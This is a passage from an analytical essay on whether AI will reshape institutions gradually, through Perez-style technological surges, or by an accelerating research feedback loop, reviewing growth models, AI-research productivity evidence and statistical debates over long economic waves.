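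Gradualists can answer that new buildings alone did not produce the gains. Managers also had to learn, by trial and error across many industries, how to arrange, staff and supervise the work. It is unclear how much of the forty-year delay came from the buildings and how much from the learning, and the answer would do much to settle how fast firms can adopt AI.

The comparison with factory electrification may hold better for public institutions. Their equivalent of an old plant is their statutes, case law, forms, databases and trained staff. A manufacturer could build an electric factory on open land and let the old one run down, but a country cannot easily open a second tax authority or court system beside the first. Officials usually have to rebuild the institution while it runs, as the owners of old factories did when they fitted new motors to old shafts.

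### What gradualists expect of institutions

Unlike Perez, gradualists do not expect a crash to precede the main benefits, and they do not divide change into fixed phases. The benefits of electrifying factories came in the 1920s, before the crash of 1929 and during what Perez calls the installation period. She could reply that the gains did not become secure or widely shared until after the New Deal. The history of the electricity industry gives her some support. Holding companies had assembled many of the regional networks with borrowed money, and several of them collapsed in the Depression. In 1935, partly because of the crash, Congress passed a law to break up the largest holding companies.

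Gradualists also do not expect the break in goals that Hall, following Kuhn, regarded as the largest kind of policy change. A medical regulator that approves an AI system for diagnosis still wants treatment to be safe and effective. In the Flash Crash of 2010, share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far. This changed a policy instrument but kept the aim of orderly markets. Gradualists can still expect a very different society in the end, because small changes can add up, as Streeck and Thelen argued. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of people's work to consist of controlling AI, and labour law that adapted to such jobs a little each year could look unfamiliar after thirty years.

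The view therefore predicts change over decades and at different times in different sectors. Work such as translation and copywriting, where mistakes do little harm and few rules apply, should change first. Medicine, criminal justice and other fields where errors do serious harm should change later, under existing regulators. Most legal change should come from adapting current law, with new statutes to fill particular gaps. A reviewer for the law journal Jotwell thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's argument counts against new laws on catastrophic harms from future AI, but not against laws on worker displacement or on present harms such as deepfakes.

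Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes a test for whether AI is changing institutions gradually or breaking with the pattern of earlier technologies. If labour markets, education and law adapt within years, the pattern is continuing, and if AI overwhelms them within months, a break becomes more likely. The test leaves out drift, in which an institution neither adapts nor visibly fails. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the consequences of failing to modernise have become obvious. Slow diffusion gives institutions time to adapt, but nothing in the gradualist account ensures that they will.

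## The case that AI breaks with all earlier technologies

Kuhn, Perez and the gradualists all draw on cases in which people did the research and ran the institutions. If advanced AI does the research, technology may change faster than institutions can adapt. If AI does the work of officials and managers, institutions may stop depending on the people they are supposed to serve.

AI could break with the past only in the size of its effects. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) ranks the agricultural and industrial revolutions above the technological revolutions that Perez counts, because those two changed the whole course of human life and electricity on its own did not. On this scale, AI could change society more than anything since the eighteenth century and still have a precedent. The claim that neither Kuhn's framework nor Perez's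 fits AI therefore requires AI to differ in kind from earlier technologies.

### How research could speed itself up

Growth economists often describe technical progress with one equation:

dA/dt = d·A^f·R^l

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, R is research effort, and d is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent l measures how much research speeds up when more researchers work at the same time, and it is usually below 1 because they duplicate one another's work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) sets l at 0.75, which means that a hundred times as much effort speeds up research only about thirtyfold. The exponent f measures how past discoveries affect new ones. It is high when old ideas help people find new ones, and negative when the easy discoveries have already been made.

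Until now, R has depended on how many people do research, and new technology has raised it only slightly. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who argue that governments should prepare now for very rapid change, give the example of the first successful plain-paper photocopier, released in 1959. It saved trips to the library for researchers, including some who were designing the next photocopier, but the gain was small and did not compound.

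Now suppose that AI systems do the research, so that R grows in proportion to A. Replacing R with c·A, where c is a constant, gives

dA/dt = d·c^l·A^(f+l)

and dividing by A gives a growth rate of d·c^l·A^(f+l−1). If f + l is below 1, the growth rate falls as technology improves. At exactly 1 it stays the same, and above 1 each advance makes the next one come sooner. The table shows how long technology takes to double if the first doubling takes ten years. Each later doubling takes 2^(1−f−l) times as long as the one before, which is 1.15 times as long when f + l is 0.8 and 0.87 times as long when it is 1.2.

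| Doubling | f + l = 0.8 | f + l = 1 | f + l = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| Second | 11.5 years | 10 years | 8.7 years |
| Fifth | 17.4 years | 10 years | 5.7 years |
| Tenth | 34.8 years | 10 years | 2.9 years |
| All ten together | 202 years | 100 years | 58 years |

In the right-hand column, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 77 years. No real technology can do that, so something outside the equation, such as a shortage of energy, would have to stop the doublings. In the left-hand column, AI still helps, but its contribution fades.

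For the economy as a whole, the evidence points to the left-hand column or worse. The figures MacAskill and Moorhouse take from a well-known study of research productivity imply an f of −1.4 in the notation used here. With l at 0.75, f + l is −0.65, so research effort that only kept pace with technology would produce a burst of growth that soon died away.

But their forecast of rapid change does not depend on this loop. They expect AI research effort to grow much faster than technology in general, because companies keep buying chips and improving algorithms. They also think a loop is more plausible within AI software, where studies suggest that doubling research effort has usually more than doubled efficiency. They think such a loop has a roughly even chance of sustaining itself.

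### A century of change in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that fitting a century of progress at recent rates into ten years would require total research effort to rise about 600-fold, or to double roughly every year. The number of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent a year. In their conservative case, AI research effort grows fivefold a year for the ten years after it matches the human total, which multiplies it about ten million times. They therefore think that a century of progress in a decade is likely, starting soon after AI research effort matches the human total, which they expect within twenty years and possibly much sooner.

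"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates what such rapid change would do to institutions by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the ten years after 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test a bomb about 200 days later. The United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union are all founded within eight months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to choose his reply to the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, the decision would probably have been different and riskier.

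Faster technological change causes trouble because some things, such as human thought and official timetables, do not speed up with it. In a second version of the thought experiment, technology advances as it really did between 1925 and 2025, but people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A modern example of a fixed timetable is the US Food and Drug Administration's requirement to announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead. In 2020 the agency held its meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this rule may have been one reason.

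At ten times the usual pace, a legislature elected for four years would face forty years' worth of change in one term. An institution that took twenty to thirty years to adjust, the lag Perez describes, would still be adjusting after a century's worth of inventions had arrived. Reformers would also lose the chance to try something, watch it fail and revise it, a method the New Deal partly relied on.

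Rapid change could also make institutions less stable. According to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), it could erode public trust in democratic systems by outpacing their ability to adapt. Hall thought that a loss of trust opens the way to new ideas, but Thatcher's allies had years to prepare theirs. Under MacAskill and Moorhouse's assumptions, a government might lose faith in its policies long before anyone had worked out an alternative.

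### AI inside institutions

Speed would be a serious problem even if AI stayed in the laboratory. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) consider what happens when governments also use it. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as the top tenth of skilled adults at a wide range of mental tasks. They use an idea from Acemoglu and his fellow economist James Robinson, that free societies exist in a "narrow corridor" between a state too strong for society to restrain and one too weak to govern. AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side.

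One of the three channels Bullock and colleagues describe is the discretion of individual officials. A benefits officer decides, for instance, whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment. An AI system might decide such cases more consistently, and a minister could change thousands of decisions by adjusting it. But officials can refuse or leak an unlawful order, and that check weakens when few of them handle cases.

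AI could also change the structure of agencies. Software would handle each case from start to finish, and the remaining staff would design and maintain the software, so fewer people would know how a policy works in practice. The third channel is democratic feedback. Governments learn what people want through elections, consultations and complaints. AI could help officials read every submission to a consultation, but it could also let a lobby group produce a million of them.

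These changes could produce a state that watches everyone cheaply, or one that loses authority to companies or armed groups with better AI. Which is more likely depends largely on who controls the strongest systems, so the argument does not lead to a single forecast. The danger also seems to be a larger version of an earlier one. ARI's *Future Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, which summarizes the same argument, says computers had already strained democracies by enabling digital surveillance and giving people new ways to undermine governments.

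*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more boldly that AI differs in kind from earlier technologies. It holds that economies and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because economies and states need people. The paper suggests that this need matters more than we notice, because we have never seen an economy or state without it. In the United States about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Firms mostly produce what people want because people have money, and most people have money because their work is useful.

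Earlier automation left this arrangement in place because it took over narrow tasks. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person has to decide which sum to do. If AI can make that decision too, workers may have no better job to move to. Wages would then shrink as a share of income, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies' profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Even the cruellest past governments needed soldiers, clerks and farmers, and eventually collapsed if they could not support them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a government staffed by AI would not face that limit.

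No one has to plan this. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to one that does not, and officials will feel similar pressure. People could try to use the state to protect their economic position, but companies that profit from replacing workers will have more money to influence it. Institutions could therefore change a great deal without the crash that Perez expects or the public failure that Hall expects.

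Partial precedents suggest that governments can be responsive even to people they do not need. Retired people do little paid work, yet pensions are among the hardest things for a democracy to cut, because pensioners vote. Governments that live on oil revenue are a closer parallel. Many rule without much consent, but Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and it kept them. Both parallels are imperfect, since pensioners and Norwegians live in states that still need other people as workers and soldiers. But Norway's experience suggests that rules made before the money arrives matter a good deal.

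The argument of Kulveit and colleagues also depends on AI continuing to improve while people lose influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies this assumption of uninterrupted technical progress in several gradual scenarios, including theirs. A war or a revolt by displaced workers might interrupt that progress.

Existing theory may be able to account for AI as a participant in institutions. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, treats AI agents as new members of firms who, like people, face competition inside and between organisations. He extends the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's principles to these agents. Ostrom found the principles, such as penalties that grow with repeated offences, in communities that managed shared resources well. If this works, institutions will need new rules for AI agents but can rely on old ideas about why rules succeed. However,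 Ostrom's communities consisted of people who had to live with one another, and a penalty may not deter an AI agent unless its designers build it to respond to penalties.

### The evidence on AI doing AI research

AI research is the natural place to look for a feedback loop, because AI companies can immediately use their own products in it. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a horizon of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for the later Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, although a correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to a fifth. By May, METR estimated a horizon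 of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

METR also warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the series became imprecise at the lengths of most interest. Success half the time is far below what most employers would accept. Test tasks also come with clear instructions and a definite way to score the answer, whereas a researcher often has to decide which question is worth asking.

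In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's actual AI research and development work, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led. The figure also measures Claude's share of the work, not how fast it gets done. A laboratory could hand a quarter of its tasks to AI and go no faster if the other three-quarters limited its pace.

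Outside tests have had less impressive results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are very few, but they fit what AI companies have published about their own models. The models often beat people at optimising a program, where a score shows whether a change helped, but do poorly at complex debugging.

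Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, made the most direct attempt to find out whether the loop can sustain itself. Their model resembles the equation above, but they try to measure how closely research effort follows technology instead of assuming that the two rise in step. They do this in three stages.

- Better algorithms come from more research. Algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computing power a given level of ability requires, has tripled each year on a 2024 estimate. Research effort has also roughly tripled. A doubling of effort therefore goes with a doubling of efficiency, which corresponds to f + l = 1.
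- Better algorithms produce more capable models. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests.
- More capable models make researchers more productive. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort again, so each point must add at least 15 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point a model scores has recently raised productivity by about 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic engineers said in a survey that Claude had made them four times as productive, which is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. A doubling of efficiency then raises research effort by a little under half, so each round of the feedback loop is weaker than the last. They conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating on its own, but they expect the return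 per point to keep rising.

Different inputs could move the result in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. A twofold gain, the top of the range that technical workers reported to METR, would give only about 4 per cent a point. But Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that estimate, their formula gives a threshold of about 7 per cent, and the loop would already sustain itself. Nobody outside the companies has the data to settle this. The researchers ask the companies to publish, among other things, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI.

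Governments may get little warning of a self-improvement loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop somewhat as epidemiologists model a disease, with a reproduction number that is above 1 when each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. In that model, the number can rise above 1 before anyone sees progress speed up. Progress can also be fast while the number is below 1, for example because companies are spending more on chips, so rapid progress in 2025 and 2026 does not show that a loop has started.

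### What could hold it back

Even a loop that sustains itself within software might not spread much further. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one. If AI reduced that process's computing needs to zero, training would still use half as much computing power as before. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, and they think faster progress is more likely in narrow areas, where a computer can check the answer, than across the economy. A government might then see rapid advances in mathematics and programming while hospitals and building sites changed slowly.

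Ideas also need testing. By one estimate, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and the rest on final training runs. If AI researchers produce ideas faster than a company can test them, the supply of chips limits progress. Outside software, a drug trial can't finish until the patients have had time to respond.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress can be fast even if some fields stand still. They add that a vast number of AI researchers could design far better experiments and extract more from existing data, and that simulations could replace some physical tests. To allow for the remaining limits, they raise their estimate of the increase in research effort needed for a century of progress in a decade to 10,000-fold, which is well below the increase they conservatively forecast.

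But they also consider a less favourable model, in which extra researchers soon run out of useful work to do in parallel and have to wait for experiments. A ten-million-fold increase in effort would then raise technological growth to about 20 per cent a year. By the same calculation, a century of progress in a decade requires 15 per cent. The 20 per cent figure does not allow for discoveries becoming harder to make, and they concede that the case then "no longer seems clear". The forecast therefore depends heavily on how much research must happen in sequence, which we know little about because nobody has ever had so many researchers.

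Institutions can slow AI down as well as fall behind it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. A planning board with no policy on AI can still limit how many chips a company runs. This weakens the view that institutions are too slow to stop AI, though a company refused in one place may build in another.

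Much of the evidence of rapid change also comes from people's reports on their own work. In METR's randomised trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools but believed afterwards that the tools had saved them time. The tools have improved greatly since, so the trial is weak evidence about AI today, but it is still a good reason to distrust a fourfold gain that engineers report from using their employer's product.

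### Earlier claims that a technology was unique

People have made this kind of claim before. In 1964 a group of American academics and activists wrote to President Lyndon Johnson that automated machines were breaking the link between work and income, and they recommended a guaranteed income for everyone. Unemployment fell over the next few years. In 1965 the economist Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. The same year the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design a still better one, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that enthusiasm for AI has collapsed twice, after the first wave of the 1950s and again after the 1980s.

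These failures are evidence against confident dates. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if a machine could do most research, because no machine of that period came close. Simon was wrong about when computers would do the work, and nobody has tested what follows when they do. Good may also have been wrong about the consequences, since by the equation above his explosion does not happen when f + l is below 1.

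*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports surveys that asked AI researchers what would happen once machines outperformed people at every task. The median answer gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive technological progress within two years of that point and an 80 per cent chance within thirty. The answers had barely changed since 2016, although AI had improved enormously. This may be because better models give respondents little new information about what happens after a threshold that AI has not yet reached.

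People who call AI unlike anything before it still tend to look for a precedent. Carvalho (2025), an economist at Oxford, argues that AI's effects could differ from those of earlier automation because it does mental work, spreads worldwide at little cost, has uses everywhere and matters to national security. He describes an unlikely but disastrous outcome in which AI breaks democratic institutions, and he thinks the closest parallel is what colonialism did to indigenous societies. If that is the right comparison, history is still useful, but the relevant cases are societies that met a stronger power from outside, rather than societies adapting to their own inventions, as in Perez's surges.

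### What this view predicts about institutions

The timetable depends on when AI can do most research. Before then, institutions may adapt as slowly as the gradualists expect, so slow reform in 2026 is not evidence against the view. Afterwards, institutions would change within years or months, and neither a financial crash nor the discrediting of experts would have to come first. The prediction is hard to check in advance, but the size of the productivity gain from each new model would give some indication of whether AI is close to that point.

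Institutions could then change either beforehand or in an emergency. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to start now, for example by working on the legal status of digital minds and removing rules that needlessly prevent agencies from using advanced AI. They think governments cannot leave everything to superintelligent advisers, because some decisions will come before such advisers exist. Governments that waited would have to improvise, and whoever held power during the emergency would have an unusual opportunity to keep it.

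The view is less definite about what institutions would become. Perez expects them to copy the methods of the best firms. If the best firms employed few people, public bodies that copied them would too, and Kulveit and colleagues' concern would apply directly to government. An agency might then work better by every ordinary measure, such as speed and cost, while citizens steadily lost influence over its decisions.

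The argument about speed and the argument about participation are also in tension. If AI did the work of government, government would not have to be slow, and much of the danger that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe would shrink. But some delays exist so that people can take part. The Food and Drug Administration could analyse a trial in an hour with AI, but the 15 days' notice before a meeting gives outsiders time to read the evidence and object. To keep up with a century of change in a decade, the agency would have to shorten that period or let AI systems object on people's behalf.

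## Whether the historical record shows successive revolutions

Claiming that AI breaks with every earlier technology requires knowing what pattern the earlier ones followed. Perez's five surges are the most detailed pattern proposed, but economists have argued since 1940 about whether history contains any such pattern. The dispute matters here because Perez's forecasts of when institutions change depend on how far a surge has progressed.

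### What a theory of waves has to show

Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income statistics, started the argument with a review of Schumpeter's *Business Cycles*. According to Perez and Murray Leach, he agreed that innovation is crucial to growth and that single industries have revolutionary spurts, but thought Schumpeter had not proved that fifty-year cycles exist or that major innovations cluster in time. Silverberg (2003) reports in *Long Waves* that Kuznets also objected that innovations spread at very different speeds, so their combined effects would tend to smooth out any wave.

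Rosenberg and Frischtak (1984), in *Technological Innovation and Long Waves*, turned such doubts into four requirements for any theory that explains long waves by technology:

- **Causation:** changes in the rate of innovation have to drive investment and output, and not merely follow them.
- **Timing:** the theory has to explain why the steps from invention to widespread use add up to a wave of about fifty years, when some technologies spread in ten years and others in eighty.
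- **Economy-wide scope:** the innovations have to affect enough industries to move the whole economy.
- **Recurrence:** the pattern has to repeat, and something in each wave has to bring on the next.

Unless the waves recur, a theory of waves only lists good and bad decades. Rosenberg (1994), in *Technological innovation and long waves*, accepted that growth varies a great deal over long periods but doubted that the variation is more than the sum of many random events.

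### Do major innovations come in clusters?

In 1975 the German economist Gerhard Mensch argued that innovations cluster because firms set radical ideas aside while their established products are profitable, and risk developing them only when a depression has made the alternatives unprofitable. Freeman and two colleagues objected that his dates came from a book not intended as a representative sample. They found weaker clustering, mostly at the start of upswings.

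Even if innovations arrived independently at a steady average rate, some would bunch together by chance. If the rate is m a year, the chance of exactly j innovations in a given year is e^(−m)·m^j/j!, known as the Poisson distribution. With m = 1, a century should contain about 37 years with no innovation, 37 with one, 18 with two and 8 with three or more, and those eight busy years would have no special cause. The variance of this distribution equals its average. A larger variance, known as overdispersion, means that events bunch more than they would if they arrived independently at a steady rate.

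Silverberg and Verspagen (2000), in *Breaking the waves*, applied this idea to basic innovations. They merged two earlier lists into a series running from 1764 to 1976, counting each innovation once and using the earliest date where the lists disagreed. After allowing for the rising frequency of innovations over time, they still found some overdispersion, but no regular spacing between the busy periods and no sign that one busy period helped cause another. They concluded that the data support only the weakest form of the clustering hypothesis and that earlier writers had overstated the evidence.

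De Groot and Franses (2005) drew a more favourable conclusion from the same list in *Cycles in basic innovations*. They fitted cycles of 66 lengths, picked the best five (5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years) and fitted those five together. The 13-year and 34-year cycles could easily be chance, with p-values of 0.11 and 0.34. The 61-year cycle had a p-value of 0.0001, which means that a fit this good would occur in about one in 10,000 samples if no such cycle existed.

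That figure is less impressive than it looks, because testing 66 lengths is likely to turn up some that fit by luck. A crude correction multiplies each p-value by 66, which leaves the 61-year cycle at about 0.007 and puts all the others at 0.3 or higher. The p-values are probably too small to begin with, because the model assumes that the variance equals the average, and Silverberg and Verspagen had found that it does not in these data. The series is also long enough for only three and a half cycles of 61 years.

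The relation between innovation and the economy also reversed. Until about 1850, innovations were scarcest at the low point of the long wave, but from the 1880s they were most frequent at that point. De Groot and Franses suggest that researchers study the reversal. Until somebody explains it, their cycles do little to meet the requirement of causation.

Perez can fairly object that neither study tests her idea of a cluster. Silverberg points out that researchers in this literature look for bunching among unrelated innovations, while Perez writes about technologies that depend on one another. A list that counts each innovation equally, ignoring its size and connections, cannot show whether a group of them formed a system.

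### Does output rise and fall in fifty-year waves?

Waves in output are hard to detect because output also grows. Statisticians have to remove the growth trend first, and the cycles that remain depend on the trend they choose. A flexible enough trend curve can leave almost any long cycle behind. Using yearly growth rates avoids this problem, but the record is still short. Silverberg thinks that identifying a fifty-year cycle takes 100 to 200 years of annual figures, and even 200 years would contain only four cycles.

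Several studies have found long waves. Bieshaar and Kleinknecht (1984), in *Kondratieff Long Waves in Aggregate Output*, compared growth in the periods that long-wave writers call upswings and downswings, and found a significant difference in a number of leading industrial countries over at least the previous hundred years. However, a hundred years contain two waves at most, and the writers who dated those waves already knew when growth had been fast and slow. Rainer Metz later used a mathematical filter to remove the slowest movements in GDP and found a cycle of 54 to 56 years. According to Silverberg, results from this method change with the years included and the filter's settings.

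Solomos Solomou, however, found no cycle close to fifty years when he analysed each country's GDP separately. De Groot and Franses report that he found cycles of about 9 and 25 years in Britain, 5, 11 and 19 in the United States, 11 and 24 in Germany, and 4.5, 8 and 20 in France. The countries also did not move together. Silverberg similarly reads the wider literature as showing that economic series vary over every length of time, and more over long periods than short ones, with no distinct peak at fifty years.

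Long swings in output may not require clusters of innovation. Silverberg and Lehnert built a model economy in which innovations arrive at random at a constant average rate. Firms can use an innovation only by buying new equipment, and they invest most in whichever equipment earns the highest profit. Output in the model swings irregularly, over periods of roughly 40 to 60 years. Silverberg also reports their finding that innovation has almost no relation to productivity growth in the same years but predicts it very well 20 to 30 years later. So there is some support for the view that innovation drives growth after a long delay, but much less for the view that it does so at regular intervals.

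### How long steam took

In *Understanding successive industrial revolutions* (2019), Alessandro Nuvolari estimated the value of Britain's steam engines from their total horsepower and the cost of replacing them, and compared it with the value of all capital.

| Year | Steam's share of capital in mining and manufacturing | Steam's share of plant, machinery and equipment in the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
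| 1760 | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 1800 | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| 1830 | 7.2% | 7.9% |
| 1870 | 9.8% | 11.0% |
| 1907 | 12.3% | 12.8% |

Perez dates the age of steam and railways from 1829 and the age of steel from 1875, yet steam's share was still rising in 1907. British industry had about 1.4 million horsepower of steam in use in 1870 and 9.1 million installed in 1907. The figures are not quite comparable, but Britain clearly installed most of its steam power during what Perez counts as the next revolution.

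Steam was also slow to spread beyond a few industries. Mining, textiles and metal manufacture had 82 per cent of the engines in 1800, 88 per cent of the horsepower in 1870 and 71 per cent in 1907. Even in those industries, workers did some essential stages by hand until late in the nineteenth century.

Steam engines made up too small a share of capital to raise growth much at first. If capital received a third of industry's income in 1800 and steam engines earned the average return, doubling the number of engines would have raised output in mining and manufacturing by only about 1 per cent. In 2004 the economic historian Nicholas Crafts made a more careful estimate that included both the extra engines per worker and the savings from better ones. He found that steam added very little to British productivity growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect after 1850, roughly a century after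 Watt's invention. Crafts and Terence Mills called it "surely misconceived" to explain nineteenth-century British growth mainly by steam.

These figures are incomplete, since a pump that keeps a mine from flooding may be worth far more than its price. The breakdown by industry also omits railways, which were central to Perez's second surge. But the figures make it difficult to fit steam into a fifty-year surge. Steam's life cycle lasted well over a century, counting from Thomas Newcomen's pumping engine of 1712. During that time engineers changed from low to high pressure, and so many other innovations appeared that it is hard to credit a particular spurt of growth to steam.

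### Three revolutions instead of five

Nuvolari prefers the older division into three industrial revolutions. The first began in Britain in the eighteenth century, the second is usually associated with electricity, steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth, and the third came with computers. He explains each with a "development block", the Swedish economist Erik Dahmén's term for a set of activities that complement and stimulate one another.

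In the first revolution, the block of related technologies consisted of coal, iron, steam engines, machine tools and other machinery. Engines drained the coal mines, coal smelted the iron, and better iron and machine tools made better engines. The parts of a block need not advance at the same speed. Textile machinery began to spread before steam did, and inventors designed most of the famous early machines for older sources of power. The block behind the third revolution consists of semiconductors, computers, software and networking equipment.

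This resembles Perez's interdependent technology systems, and Nuvolari says his scheme agrees with much of what she and Freeman proposed. Roughly, his first revolution covers her first two surges and his second covers her third and fourth. The difference matters for timing, because a revolution that lasts a century may include several crashes and rounds of reform.

He also doubts that new ways of organising work replace the old ones. Small workshops and home production survived alongside factories throughout the nineteenth century. In some branches of the wool and cotton trades, owners gathered workers into factories to use the same hand tools they had used at home, apparently to supervise them more easily. Machinery later gave factories a technical advantage. On this evidence, an organisation can change before the technology that people credit for the change, whereas Perez generally expects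 the technology to come first.

### Perez's reply

Perez answers that tests of long waves do not apply to her surges, which trace the spread of a technological revolution rather than the rises and falls of GDP. The surges start when the new technologies are still too small to show up in national output, so each of the first three begins 14 to 23 years before the matching wave in Schumpeter's scheme.

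This is a good answer to Solomou, since the absence of a fifty-year cycle in GDP doesn't count against a theory that does not predict one. It is less effective against Nuvolari, because his figures measure the diffusion Perez says she is describing. She could point to railways, or argue that a technology can reorganise an economy while it is still a small part of the capital stock. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody can check them because she gives no figure for how far a revolution should have spread by its turning point.

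The best statistical support for surges comes from research on infrastructure. Nebojsa Nakicenovic and others traced how successive transport and energy systems replaced one another. Silverberg reports that these systems often took about fifty years to spread and followed one another at similar intervals. Other technologies spread faster and at irregular intervals, and nobody knows why infrastructure is so regular. Perez gives every revolution its own infrastructure, so her theory needs this kind of measurement.

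Perez and Murray Leach write that long-wave researchers begin with a pattern in the statistics and look for its cause, while their own school begins by recognising that technologies come in revolutions and then studies how these spread. But Nuvolari disputes whether technologies come in those particular revolutions, so a defence against him cannot assume that they do. Perez and Murray Leach had hoped to compare the data behind the rival schemes but gave up because the data were too scarce and disputed. For the British Industrial Revolution alone, four groups of scholars had produced conflicting growth figures.

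Silverberg warned in 2003 that long-wave researchers who rejected statistical testing would "retreat into metaphysics". Perez's theory could avoid this if someone listed the technologies in a surge, chose a measure of their spread and said in advance how far they should have spread when the crash comes. Until then, her reply protects the theory mainly by giving up predictions that could have failed.

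### Five cases, chosen afterwards

The starting dates of Perez's surges are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years apart, an average of 50. If the three middle dates had fallen at random between 1771 and 1971, the gaps would be this even only about 2% of the time. The evenness is less striking because Perez knew about long waves when she picked the dates.

Perez could have started the fourth surge with Carl Benz's motor car of 1886 instead of the Model T, and the fifth with the transistor of 1947 instead of the microprocessor. The gaps between surges would then be 58, 46, 11 and 61 years, and chance would produce gaps at least as even about one time in seven. She looks for the moment when a technology becomes cheap enough to attract many imitators, but that moment is much easier to recognise decades later.

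Lists of revolutions compiled in hindsight also leave out those that people expected but that never came. In 1955 a forecaster might well have expected nuclear electricity to meet all of Perez's conditions for a key input, including falling cost and use in every industry. Perez could fairly answer that the input must already be cheap, and nuclear power never was. But that means one can apply her test only after the price has fallen.

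The theory also has many parts and very few cases to test them against, since only four surges have run their course. Even if a golden age followed a crash and reform in all four, the sequence might still be far from a law, because something that happens half the time will happen four times in a row once in sixteen. The four cases are also not independent, because the politicians of the 1930s had read about earlier depressions and the institutions left over from one surge affected the next.

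The cases also come only from the countries that led each surge, which were Britain for the first two, the United States and Germany for the third, and the United States for the fourth and fifth. Countries that follow can import a technology after its worst crash, or copy an institution before they have the industry it was meant for. Perez's sequence could therefore be right about Britain and the United States but still be a poor guide to what Brazil or Indonesia will do.

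### What a forecaster can still use

The historical record supports expecting a long delay between a major innovation and its full effect on productivity. Twenty to thirty years is a reasonable first guess, but steam took much longer. The record does not justify counting forward from 1971 to predict the next revolution, or from the start of a boom to predict the year of reform. Forecasters can also look for the slowest part of one of Nuvolari's blocks, since it can hold up the other parts. For example, fast processors were of limited use to most firms until software and networks caught up.

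Steam power was concentrated in a few industries, which suggests that institutions will also change industry by industry, as British labour law did. The first Factory Act with paid inspectors came in 1833, 62 years after Arkwright's mill opened, and covered only textile mills. Parliament restricted work in coal mines in 1842 and extended the factory laws to most other industries in the 1860s. It was mainly concerned with child labour, not steam power, so the spread of steam engines does not fully explain the order of these laws. But the laws reached mills and mines, where the new way of working was most concentrated, a generation before they reached ordinary workshops. A forecaster who knew which industries had changed most, and who was complaining about them, could have guessed that order without deciding whether there had been one revolution or two.

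## Whether AI is a new revolution or a later stage of the computer revolution

Any forecast for AI from Perez's sequence depends on which surge AI belongs to. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a former IBM executive who often writes about her work, gives the installation and deployment periods 20 to 30 years each. If AI started its own surge with the ImageNet result of 2012, installation would end between 2032 and 2042. If the surge started with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, installation would end between 2042 and 2052. In both cases, institutions that suit AI would come only after installation ends. But if AI is a late stage of the surge that began with Intel's microprocessor in 1971, those institutions are already overdue.

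Whether AI is a new revolution also affects the advice to governments, because Perez thinks the state should give investors room to experiment early in a revolution and steer the technology later. An AI company that wants light regulation therefore has a reason to call AI a new revolution, whether or not the history supports that.

### Perez's answer

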